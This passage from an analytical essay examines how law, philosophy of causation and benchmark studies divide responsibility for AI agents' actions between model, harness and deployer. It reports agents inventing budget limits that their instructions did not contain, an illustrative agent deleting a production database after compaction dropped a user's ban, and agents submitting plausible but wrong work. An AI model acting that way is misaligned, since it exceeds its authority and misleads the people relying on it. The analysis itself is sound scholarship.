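Many legal rules depend on intent, which makes them hard to apply if the agent has no mind and no person intended the act. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that intent in law has never depended only on someone's actual mental state. In the 1954 case Lucy v. Zehmer, a man claimed that he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke. The court rejected the argument because it judged his intent by what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by imputing their employees' mental states to them. American statutes recognise contracts that software forms without human review, and the decision to deploy the software supplies the intent.

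Gervais and Nay separate the question of whether an AI is a legal person from the question of how the law should attribute its conduct. They oppose legal personhood for AI, but think courts can treat its conduct as intentional for particular purposes. They propose five factors:

- how far the system chooses its own means without real-time human control;
- whether it persists towards a goal when it meets obstacles;
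- whether its design leads people to rely on it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain or reconstruct;
- where people use it, with a lower threshold in areas such as healthcare or with children.

The same conduct might count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial.

Two experiments support the first two factors. In 50 trials, an agent had to build a web server while the researchers injected failures such as missing software and corrupted settings. It sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal, which is compatible with a true switching rate of up to about 6%. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents made up budget limits that were not in their instructions. Neither experiment compared models or harnesses, so they don't show whether the model or the harness made the agents persistent. This hardly matters for Gervais and Nay's purpose,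 because the law would attribute the conduct to a person or company either way.

Gervais and Nay treat autonomy in the opposite way to the defence that California abolished. Under agency law, the rules on people who act for others, an employer who gives an employee more discretion generally takes on more risk. Gervais and Nay apply this to AI, so greater autonomy strengthens the case against the company that deployed the agent. The company's decision to deploy the agent need not explain the particular act, since agency law already binds people to acts of their agents that they neither foresaw nor wanted.

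Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind. Gervais and Nay look for it in the decision to deploy, which is reckless if the company consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. As evidence about agents accumulates, companies will find it harder to claim they didn't know the risks. A vendor that had read Chen's results, for example, could hardly deny knowing that compaction can remove a prohibition.

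Some courts go further and treat what software does as the company's own act. In Anderson v. TikTok, a US appeals court held that recommending a "Blackout Challenge" video to a user was TikTok's own expressive conduct. This is the most literal version of the view that builders act. But the court was deciding whether TikTok could use a law that protects platforms from liability for other people's content, so it did not need to decide which part of the software had selected the video.

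The law on animals separates the question of who acted from the question of who is liable. A keeper who knows that a dog is dangerous must pay when it bites someone, although the dog did the biting. Gervais and Nay note that AI systems, unlike animals, have designers, so courts have more people to consider. Developers shape behaviour through training, deployers set the context and safeguards, integrators fit the system into a workflow, and users decide how far to rely on it. Gervais and Nay want responsibility to follow these roles but give no formula for dividing it.

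## The view that the answer depends on what is being explained

On a fifth view, people who name different causes for an agent's action often don't disagree, because they are explaining different things. The model's weights, the text it received, the developer's training methods, a vendor's compaction routine and a firm's carelessness with a password can all help cause the same deletion.

The philosopher Khalifa gives the example of Jane, who did well in chemistry. The explanation for why Jane did well rather than John is very different from the explanation for why she did well in chemistry rather than biology. Perhaps she studied harder than John, but had a better teacher in chemistry than in biology. Both explanations concern the same result but compare it with different alternatives.

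To apply this to agents, we need an account of what makes something a cause and an account of how comparisons select among causes.

### Causes as things one could change

The philosopher James Woodward holds that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the idea with a barometer. Low readings go with storms because air pressure causes both, but moving the dial doesn't bring a storm. An experiment with the dial can still mislead if the experimenter sets it to match the air pressure, because storms will then follow low readings anyway.

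Woodward therefore sets conditions on what counts as an intervention. Suppose we want to know whether the choice of model (X) affects whether an agent deletes a database (Y).

- The intervention alone must fix X. If an automatic router can send some requests to another model, the experimenter has not fixed the model.
- The intervention must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. If the harness loads a different system prompt for each model, swapping the model also swaps the prompt.
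- Nothing that causes the intervention may affect Y by another route. A firm that gives its riskiest jobs to its best model may see that model in the most accidents, whatever the model's tendencies.
- Other causes of Y must keep their values, except those through which X affects Y. The task, permissions and temperature should therefore be the same for both models.

Counts of incidents by model name usually fail the third condition because firms choose models for reasons that also affect accident risk.

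The effect of changing X from x′ to x is then a difference between two expected outcomes:

effect = E[Y | do(x), B] − E[Y | do(x′), B]

where "do" means that an intervention sets the value, and B stands for the background circumstances. B has to appear in the formula because the same change of model may have a large effect in one harness and none in another.

On Woodward's account, absences can be causes. A gardener's failure to water a plant causes its death, because watering it would have changed the outcome. Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe instead argued that a continuous physical process that transfers something such as energy must connect a cause to its effect. On a simple version of that theory, a missing instruction causes nothing. The disagreement matters for deleted databases because two of the most useful explanations are absences: the ban that the summary omitted and the confirmation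 step that Railway's interface lacked. Engineers have a good reason to side with Woodward, since adding the missing item may prevent the next deletion.

A cause can also work by several routes at once. Suppose a new model is less likely to run destructive commands but also writes more, so its transcripts fill the context window sooner and the harness compacts them more often. If the first change prevents as many deletions as the extra compaction causes, swapping the models leaves the product's deletion rate unchanged, even though the network itself affects deletions. In Woodward's terms, the choice of model is then not a total cause of the deletions, but it is still a direct cause. An experimenter could show this by giving both models the same contexts, which blocks the route through compaction.

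Backup causes need similar care. If a scheduled script would have dropped the same database a minute later, stopping the agent would not have saved it. Woodward solves this by holding the script inactive, as it in fact was, and varying what the agent does. Geneticists use this method when a second group of genes takes over from a disabled one.

### Why this rather than that

Most events have more causes than anyone would mention in explaining them. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, argues that people choose among these causes by comparing what happened with an alternative, which he calls a foil. An Indian farmer may blame a famine on drought, while an official at the World Health Organization may blame the government for failing to store food. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food explains why India had a famine when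 other countries with droughts did not.

Lipton's rule is roughly that a good answer cites a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the foil. Suppose Smith developed paresis, a disease caused by untreated syphilis, and Jones did not. Smith's syphilis explains the difference if Jones never had syphilis. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis still caused Smith's paresis, but it does not explain why Smith developed paresis and Jones did not.

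David Lewis had proposed that the answer must instead be a cause of the event that would not have been a cause of the foil. Lipton's rule is better, as a case with two agents shows. Suppose agents A and B use different models and both lose a ban during compaction, but only A deletes the database. A's compaction helped cause A's deletion and would not have caused a deletion by B, which went through its own compaction. Lewis's rule therefore accepts A's compaction as an explanation of why A deleted the database and B did not, while Lipton's rule excludes it because B lost the ban too.

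The foil also determines what to hold constant. The question "What would have been different if there had been no famine?" has too many possible answers. Comparing India with other drought-stricken countries holds the drought constant, along with every other similarity, including those nobody has noticed. Likewise, someone who runs two models in the same harness can hold the harness's compaction routine constant without knowing how it works.

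Lipton's example of a smoking car shows why a complete list of causes can be less useful than a contrast. Many causes of the black smoke also make the car run, so removing one might stop the engine. To repair the car, a mechanic needs to know why it is smoking rather than running normally. Similarly, one answer to "why did the agent delete the database at all?" is that it could run commands, but taking away that ability would also prevent the clean-up. Asking "why did it delete the production database rather than clean up the test copy?" is more likely to identify the missing ban or the exposed password.

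### Triggers and structures

Some contrasts are between two moments, and others are between two set-ups. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske (2004) makes a related distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are structuring causes, because they are why moving the mouse has that effect. Dretske uses the distinction to argue that what a mental state represents can help explain behaviour even though a biological event triggers it.

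In the invented case of the customer tables, the developer's message "carry on" triggered the model's destructive command. The model's training and the earlier compaction were structuring causes, since they explain why that message led to a deletion rather than harmless work. The command then triggered the server to drop the database. The structuring causes of that step were the harness's code and the agent's permissions.

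The model and the harness can therefore each trigger actions and structure them. Training structures how the model responds to a message, and the harness can trigger a reply by sending one. The distinction between triggering and structuring is more useful when applied to the people involved. A developer who trains a model, or a manager who grants a permission, usually helps structure many later actions without triggering any particular one.

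### Two models in two harnesses

Suppose a firm tests models A and B in harnesses H1 and H2. It runs all four combinations many times on the same jobs and records the share of runs in which the agent deletes something without authorisation. The numbers are invented.

| | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 2% |
| Model B | 4% | 2% |

In H1, A's deletion rate is 36 percentage points higher than B's, and the model explains the difference because the harness is the same for both. A's own rate is 38 points higher in H1 than in H2, which the harness explains, since the model hasn't changed. A manager choosing between models and an engineer choosing between harnesses could each quote the right figure and think the other was mistaken.

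These figures add up to 74 points, although the highest and lowest rates are only 38 points apart, so they cannot be shares of a common total. Suppose the firm moves from A in H1 to B in H2. Changing the model first lowers the rate by 36 points, and changing the harness then lowers it by only two more. Changing the harness first lowers the rate by 38 points, and changing the model then has no further effect. The firm could average the two orders and credit the model with 18 points and the harness with 20, but neither change would have its credited effect in either order.

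The reason is that the effects of model and harness are not additive. Replacing model B with model A makes no difference in harness H2, and replacing H2 with H1 adds two percentage points when the model is B. If the effects were additive, A in H1 would delete in 4% of runs. It deletes in 40%, and the extra 36 points come from an interaction that appears only when A and H1 are combined.

Some interactions disappear when we measure effects differently. For example, if H1 raised one model's rate from 2% to 20% and another's from 4% to 40%, the second model's rate would rise by more percentage points, but both rates would rise tenfold. The interaction in the firm's table remains whether we compare percentage points, ratios or odds, because A and B have the same rate in H2 and different rates in H1.

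Neither the model nor the harness answers other questions about the table. A does not delete more often than B in H2, so the question of why it does has no answer. And if one run of A in H1 deletes a table and the next does not, the explanation must be something that differed between the runs, such as the job, the context or the sampler's random choice.

### Shares of the variance

People often want a single figure for how much of an agent's behaviour comes from the model. The usual statistical method is analysis of variance, which divides the spread in results among the factors that vary.

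If all four combinations are equally common, the average deletion rate is 12%. Model A averages 21% and B averages 3%, so each is 9 points from the overall average. H1 averages 22% and H2 averages 2%, so each is 10 points from that average. Adding the two deviations to the average predicts 12 + 9 + 10 = 31% for A in H1, 9 points below the true rate. The predictions for the other three combinations are also wrong by 9 points, two too high and one too low. Squaring 9, 10 and 9 gives variance components of 81 for the model, 100 for the harness and 81 for the interaction.

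If the two models stay equally common but one harness becomes more common than the other, the averages give more weight to that harness, and the components change.

| Share of deployments using H1 | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81 (31%) | 100 (38%) | 81 (31%) |
| 10% | 3.24 (5%) | 36 (53%) | 29.16 (43%) |
| 90% | 262.44 (80%) | 36 (11%) | 29.16 (9%) |

The model's share is 5% when most deployments use H2 and 80% when most use H1, even though the weights, the harnesses' code and all four deletion rates are the same in both cases.

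In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin made this argument about attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. He called the analysis of variance "local" because its result depends on which genotypes and environments are common in the population. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. Counting no longer works when one man only prepares mortar for the other, and Lewontin thought it absurd to measure their shares of the work by volume of material.

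Lewontin mainly objected to the inference that if genes account for a large share of the variance, changing the environment would do little. If every firm used H1, the model would account for all the variance between deployments, because the harness would not vary. Yet moving A to H2 would cut its deletion rate from 40% to 2%.

He also argued that removing one source of variation need not reduce the total. When all four combinations are equally common, the variance is 262. If every firm standardised on H1, there would be no variation between harnesses, but the variance would rise to 324 because the models differ most under H1. If every firm standardised on H2, the variance would fall to zero.

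Lewontin wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction, the outcome for each genotype in each environment. He showed fruit-fly data in which different genetic lines survived best at different temperatures, so no ranking of the lines held at every temperature. The firm's table of deletion rates is a norm of reaction for two models and two harnesses. It helps the firm predict the effect of changing the model or the harness, which the shares alone can't do.

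He made an exception for cases where the differences between genotypes are the same in every environment. In such a case, changing the model would have the same effect in every harness, though the shares of variance would still depend on how common each harness was. But finding little interaction in a narrow test does not show that the effect is the same everywhere. A firm that tested A and B only in harnesses like H2 would find no interaction and would not learn what A does in H1.

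Northcott extends Lewontin's critique, arguing that the analysis of variance is poorly suited to measuring the strength of causes. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, agrees that it is difficult to infer causes from observed differences, but criticises Lewontin's examples for not clearly distinguishing effects from measurable factors. The firm's table is open to the same criticism, because "H1" is a label for thousands of lines of code, and a 38-point difference between harnesses doesn't identify the lines responsible.

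The shares can still be useful for prediction. An insurer that covers today's deployments may want to know how well it can predict a customer's risk from their choice of model, and the current mix of products is then the right one to use. But the insurer could not use the 21% that *EigenBench* attributed to models, for example, to work out how much a model's values would change under a new set of personas.

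### How specific the cause should be

After identifying H1 as the difference-maker, we can ask whether "H1" is the right description of the cause. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) recounts Stephen Yablo's example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red targets and nothing else. When Sophie pecks at a scarlet target, Yablo holds that the target's redness caused her to peck, and that "its being scarlet caused her to peck" is false, or at least a worse explanation. The second claim is too specific because it leaves out that she would have pecked at any other shade of red.

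Yablo calls this requirement proportionality. Woodward's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, on The Brains Blog, explains it in terms of how fully a causal claim represents the ways the effect depends on the cause. A claim can also be too general. Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. "A dose above 50 mg" is too general, since 100 mg would have failed, and "exactly 150 mg" is too specific, since 200 mg would have worked. The proportionate cause is a dose of at least 150 mg.

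"H1 caused the deletions" may be too specific, like "scarlet", if any harness that drops prohibitions from its summaries would have the same effect. "Compaction caused the deletions" is probably too general, because in *The Missing Boundary* agents stayed within their authority after compaction as long as the summary kept the user's restrictions. "The model received a context without the restriction" is better than either, although Chen's results show that it does not fit every model or rule.

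"Model A" may also be too specific if every model trained to finish tasks without asking behaves the same way. A more proportionate explanation might not name any product. It would be less useful for a headline but more useful to a firm that plans to replace both A and H1.

### Whether the lowest level does all the work

Proportionality also bears on an argument that higher-level causes are redundant. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed it against the popular view that mental states depend on physical states but are not identical to them. *Type Physicalism and Causal Exclusion* states two of the argument's premises. The first is that mental properties supervene on physical ones, meaning that anything with a mental property also has a physical property that guarantees the mental one. The second is that no event has more than one sufficient cause at a time, except in cases like a victim hit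 by two fatal bullets at once.

Suppose an intention causes a monkey to reach for a piece of fruit. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, some state of the monkey's neurons is enough to produce the reach. The intention supervenes on that state. According to Kim's exclusion principle, the neural state therefore excludes the intention as a cause.

A similar argument would deny that the lack of a ban in an agent's instructions led it to delete a database. According to this argument, particular numbers in memory and lines of code were enough to produce the deletion, so the missing ban contributed nothing more.

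List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), reply that being sufficient for an effect is different from making a difference to it. On their definition, property F makes a difference to property G if

- (i) G is present in all relevantly similar situations where F is present;
- (ii) G is absent in all relevantly similar situations where F is absent.

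They discuss experiments in which Richard Andersen's team at Caltech recorded neurons in monkeys' brains and predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5% accuracy. The predictions used average firing rates, and many different patterns of individual firings can produce the same average. So if the exact pattern had not occurred, another pattern for the same intention probably would have, and the monkey would still have reached for the target. The intention therefore meets both conditions, but the exact pattern fails condition (ii).

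In this case the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, the reverse of what Kim's principle implies. List and Menzies show that exclusion can also work in Kim's direction. If a pigeon pecks only at crimson, being crimson makes the difference rather than being red. They also prove that both levels can be causes in some systems where a slight change in the lower-level state would remove the effect. Which of these is true depends on the facts about each system.

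Researchers could test this on an agent by rewording a summary that lacks the ban. If the agent usually deletes the database whatever the wording, the missing ban makes the difference, not the exact wording. If the agent deletes the database only after one particular wording, that wording makes the difference. List and Menzies's conditions are all-or-nothing, so an experiment that measures deletion rates would have to compare probabilities instead.

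Kim answered that he meant a stronger relation than difference-making, in which a cause generates or produces its effect. List and Menzies object that nobody has explained production clearly. If it means only that the cause guarantees the effect, a man's taking a contraceptive pill would produce his not becoming pregnant. They may be right about Kim, but many claims that the model did it probably rely on a looser idea of production. The model produced the command, while the missing ban only failed to prevent it.

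*Mental causation and exclusion* also criticizes List and Menzies's difference-making account, arguing that it does not solve Kim's problem. *Difference-Making, Closure, and Exclusion* discusses the principle that anything causally sufficient for an effect is a cause of it. If that principle is true, evidence for sufficient physical causes also counts against List and Menzies's revised exclusion principle. An intention and a neural state could then both cause the same movement.

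Even if Kim is right, the exclusion argument does not help us choose between the model and the agent system. The argument is about whether a property or the lower-level state that realises it is the cause, and the model is only part of what realises the agent system's behaviour. If lower levels always excluded higher ones, the voltages in the chips would also exclude the model as a cause. List notes in *Causation and causal explanation* that similar arguments arise about social systems, where the actions of individuals seem to leave nothing for a group to cause. The same problem arises for a group of agents, with instances in place of people.

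### Whether the choice of contrast is arbitrary

If the answer depends on the contrast, everyone involved seems free to choose a convenient one. The vendor of H1 can blame A by asking why it deletes more than B, and A's developer can blame H1 by asking why it leads to more deletions than H2.

But neither company can choose the answer to its question. In H1, replacing A with B cuts deletions by 36 points, whatever A's developer would prefer. An experiment that satisfied Woodward's conditions could prove either company wrong. If B had also deleted in 40% of runs in H1, the vendor's question would have rested on a false assumption. The two answers appear to conflict because half of each question has been left out.

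The numbers alone don't show which contrast matters. A firm with a long contract for H1 needs to know how models compare, because it cannot change the harness. A harness vendor whose customers choose their own models needs to know how H1 performs with each model.

People also choose foils by what they think should have happened. If most of the industry keeps user restrictions during compaction, H2 will seem normal and H1 will seem to be the fault. Likewise, if most models ask before deleting anything, B will seem normal and A will seem to be the fault. Carro and Lagnado's participants may have made a similar judgement about the man who ordered the hack.

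Woodward offers a partial guide. He observes that people trust a causal claim more when it would still hold in slightly different circumstances. List and Menzies illustrate this with two cases from Lewis. In the first, someone is shot at point-blank range, which would kill them in almost any circumstances. In the second, Lewis writes a job reference for one candidate, so another candidate takes a job in a distant city, where she meets and marries someone. One of their descendants later dies. That person would never have existed without the reference, but it sounds wrong to say that the reference caused the death, because so many small changes would have broken the connection.

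By this standard, "model A causes deletions" and "harness H1 causes deletions" are both weak claims about the firm's table. A's extra deletions disappear in H2, and H1 raises B's deletion rate by only two points. "A causes deletions in H1" is stronger, if it holds across different jobs and wordings. But Woodward thinks the circumstances in which a causal claim should hold depend on the field. Economists sometimes require a causal relation to hold when people's information changes, and geneticists usually require one to hold when social conventions change. Researchers who study agents have no settled rule for this, so they can agree on all four deletion rates and still disagree about whether a tendency that appears only in H1 is a fact about A.

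## Whether capability belongs to the model: experiments that swap the harness

Claims about what a model can do raise the same problem as claims about what it tends to do. Companies usually report capability as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. If the tasks require tools, the score depends on both the model and the harness, though headlines often mention only the model. Researchers can measure the harness's effect by running the same weights on the same tasks in another harness.

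### Claude Opus 4.5 at 42% and 78%

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. In the hardest version, the agent receives a paper's code, installs whatever the code needs, runs it and answers questions about the results. Researchers at Princeton include the benchmark in their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models in standard harnesses. In late 2025 they reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% (19 of 45 tasks) in CORE-Agent, their harness for this benchmark. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Anthropic's Claude Code, and it scored 78% (35 of 45). Both scores are listed on the leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

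Carlini also found errors in the marking. According to the Princeton team's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the automatic marking had rejected correct answers over tiny rounding differences, and some questions had more than one valid interpretation. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand and accepted them on eight affected tasks. They removed a ninth task because it needed a dataset that was no longer online. The score rose to 95%, with two failures, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

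Only part of the rise from 42% to 95% is due to the harness. The leaderboard lists a corrected score for the Claude Code run but not for the CORE-Agent run, so the fair comparison uses the original marking, under which CORE-Agent scored 42% and Claude Code scored 78%. That gap is 16 tasks, too many to attribute to chance. Three other Claude models also ran in both harnesses.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
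|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 was the best of the four models in CORE-Agent and the worst in Claude Code. Each score comes from one run, so the smaller gaps could be noise. The two Sonnet runs in CORE-Agent also used a high reasoning setting, which the Claude Code entries don't list.

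The Princeton team suggests two explanations. Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. The first explanation cannot account for Sonnet 4's gain, if that gain is real, because Sonnet 4 is older than the 4.5 series.

### A thesis about comparable models

Zhang and colleagues argue from cases like this that on long tasks, the harness often affects scores more than the choice among leading models of comparable capability. For example, on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult software problems, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in a standard harness called SEAL. Opus 4.5 had the highest of those scores, and it scored 55.4% in Claude Code. Changing the harness raised its score by 9.5 points, about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six models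 in SEAL.

Those figures come from a leaderboard published by Morph, a software vendor, not from a controlled experiment. Different teams build public harnesses with different budgets, and two entries can differ in many ways besides the harness. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and ran their own factorial test.

The experiment tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an agent solves by editing code so that hidden tests pass. Every combination had two runs and the same 50-step limit. The "minimal" harness gave the model its whole history and raw error messages, and did not retry failed tool calls. The "improved" harness shortened the history, retrieved relevant earlier steps, offered fewer tools and retried failures. The "full" harness added self-checks, a detector for repeated actions and the ability to return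 to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness changed the score by 2.5 to 5 points. On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. Each model came first in one harness, although Kimi K2.6 led in the improved harness by one success in 200 attempts.

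Judging by the logs, the harness mattered because models in the minimal harness often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else. The full harness caught failed edits and test commands that had tested nothing. Kimi K2.6 gained mostly from the first upgrade and GLM-5.1 mostly from the second, so which harness features help depends on the model.

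But the ratio of 7.8 depends heavily on the design. Zhang and colleagues chose these models because their scores on a public coding leaderboard were nearly equal (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), and they designed the harnesses to be very different. Leaving out the minimal harness lowers the ratio to about 3.3. Adding a hypothetical fourth model that scores 20 points below GPT-5.4 in every harness makes the variance between models about four times the variance between harnesses.

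Restricting the thesis to comparable models is reasonable for a firm choosing among the leading ones. But the restriction itself makes the model's share small, because models count as comparable when they score about the same. The thesis therefore does not show that models contribute little to what agents can do.

### Harnesses in ordinary use

Few developers would choose the minimal harness for serious work, so comparisons of released products better reflect the choices people face. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in the harnesses Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 command-line tasks. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the pass rates were 48%, 50% and 50%. With MiniMax M2.5, they were 38%, 46% and 46%. The harnesses differed by 0 to 8 points, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

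Token use varied far more. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task and Goose about 28,000, a 40-fold difference. OpenCode took only slightly more turns, so most of the difference came from the amount of text in each turn. The difference in price may be smaller, because Vats and Golev's totals include cached text, for which providers charge less.

They also report that each harness failed in its own way with both models. Their counts support this best for OpenHands-SDK, the only harness in which agents submitted plausible but wrong solutions, 14 times in 100 runs. Some of the other patterns reflect the set-up. For example, OpenCode never hit a turn limit because it had none.

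METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that changing the harness had a similarly small effect on what models could do. It measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a task takes a human when an agent has a 50% chance of completing it. In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with its own harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. Triframe has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before it carries one out.

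METR compared the harnesses by repeatedly resampling its results. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. Claude Code and Codex may have been at a disadvantage because they are built for use with a person present. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present.

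Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent on one set of tasks, but on another set it did equally well in Claude Code and in a simple loop. Because the tasks differed, the results are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that the CORE-Bench gap arose at least partly because CORE-Agent limited the model, and not because Claude Code gave it an ability that simpler harnesses do not.

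None of these studies shows how much scores vary when the same run is repeated. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used repeat runs as a control. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run unchanged altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Switching harnesses also altered 13%, and switching models altered 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

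Some combinations of model and harness did stand out. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. One likely reason is that OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit. This happened in 34 runs, 33 of which failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks but by less than two on the larger set. Liu and Han conclude that which harness is better depends on the model.

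They also estimate that a study with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. Vats and Golev therefore cannot rule out a moderate harness effect with only 50 tasks, and many published gains from a single run could be noise.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, however, found that harnesses explained more of the variation in scores on the Princeton leaderboard than models did. Their analysis covered 18 models on several benchmarks and allowed for the benchmark and the cost of each run. In the strongest cases, switching from a general harness to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. On one benchmark a specialised harness helped every model, while on another it helped some and hurt others.

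Gundlach and colleagues' result concerns value for money rather than capability. Expensive runs often use stronger models, so controlling for cost may remove some of the model's contribution. Most of the specialised harnesses also appeared on only one benchmark, and the comparison used only one general harness. Gundlach and colleagues say a weaker general harness would have made the specialised ones look better.

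### The range of models decides the answer

Whether the model or the harness affects scores more can depend on which models are compared. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, between 7 November and 2 December 2026. The models attempted 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, and all but one ran in five harnesses. Across the 18 models with complete results, the typical gap between the best and worst model in the same harness was 47.9 points, while the typical gap between the best and worst harness for the same model was 8.3 points. Among the five highest-scoring models, the gaps were 7.9 points between models and 9.6 points between harnesses.

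Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses, but OpenClaw ranked only third on average. The marking is a more serious limitation, because an agent passed only if it met every requirement. In the restaurant task, 518 of 846 attempts failed solely because the agent did not name the right sources. A harness that prompts models to cite files could score higher on such tasks without making the models better at choosing restaurants.

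Other studies fit the same pattern. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), 12 models scored between 4.3% and 21.1% in the same harness, while changing the harness moved GPT-5.5's score by 4.9 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 7.2. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, estimated that the range of model effects across 54 benchmarks was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. But they picked models from several capability tiers, from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, which enlarged the model's share, whereas Zhang and colleagues' choice had reduced it.

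*MASEval* (2026) compared models within one tier and found that the harness mattered about as much as the model. In its most extreme case, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.4 on a set of travel tasks in one harness and 59.5 in another.

| Test | Gap between models, in points | Gap between harnesses, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues, 18 models | 47.9 | 8.3 |
| Koc and colleagues, top five models | 7.9 | 9.6 |
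| *Agents' Last Exam*, 12 models | 16.8 | 4.9 and 7.2 |
| Vats and Golev, two models | 4 to 10 | 2 and 8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, three similar models | 2.5 to 5 | 8.5 to 13 |

In most of these tests, changing the harness moved scores by about 5 to 10 points. The gaps between models vary much more, so whether changing the harness moves scores more than changing the model depends mainly on which models the researchers included.

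The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models depend less on their harness. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which tested models on long series of coding requests, changing the harness left GPT-5.6's score the same in one case and cut GLM-5.3-Flash's by 29.3 points in another. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in each of seven harnesses. Stronger models' results varied less across harnesses on a lenient measure of success, but how often they earned full credit varied no less than it did for weaker models. Koc and colleagues' top five models were no less sensitive to the harness than the rest.

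The harness's effect also depends on how difficult the conditions are. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to a context of 20,480 tokens, very little for a coding task. Two versions of one harness kept the same record, but one shortened old tool results and responded when work repeated or stalled. That version solved 72 of 169 tasks, compared with 43 for the other. Managing context well helps little when everything fits, which may be one reason several tests of finished products found such small differences.

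### Training a model inside a harness

Swapping the harness cleanly separates the model's contribution from the harness's only if training has not fitted the weights to a particular harness, and it often has. Developers now train models on records of agents at work, or let a model attempt tasks in a harness and reward its successes. In the first section's notation, such training adjusts θ so that π_θ(· | c_H(s)) gives good replies to the contexts that harness H builds. The model learns how to solve the tasks, but it also learns H's tool format, how H reports errors and when to give H a plan. Some of these habits are useless or harmful in another harness.

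In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a model's ability to work well with a given harness "harness-use capability". They ran several models in each of four harnesses on six benchmarks, and which harness worked best depended on both the model and the benchmark. This capability is stored in the model's weights, but describing it requires naming a harness.

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, measured how well such training transfers. Most public training data for coding agents comes from the harness OpenHands. They tested models trained on that data in four harnesses, along with the models from which developers had made them. These are the pass rates on SWE-bench Verified for two such pairs:

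| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego, trained from it | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius, trained from it | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

The Nebius model lost 29 points when it moved from OpenHands to mini-swe-agent. SWE-Lego almost stopped working in OpenCode, which could not parse its tool calls. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that training teaches models the conventions of one harness, because the untrained models varied less between harnesses. The untrained models still varied by 14 and 21 points.

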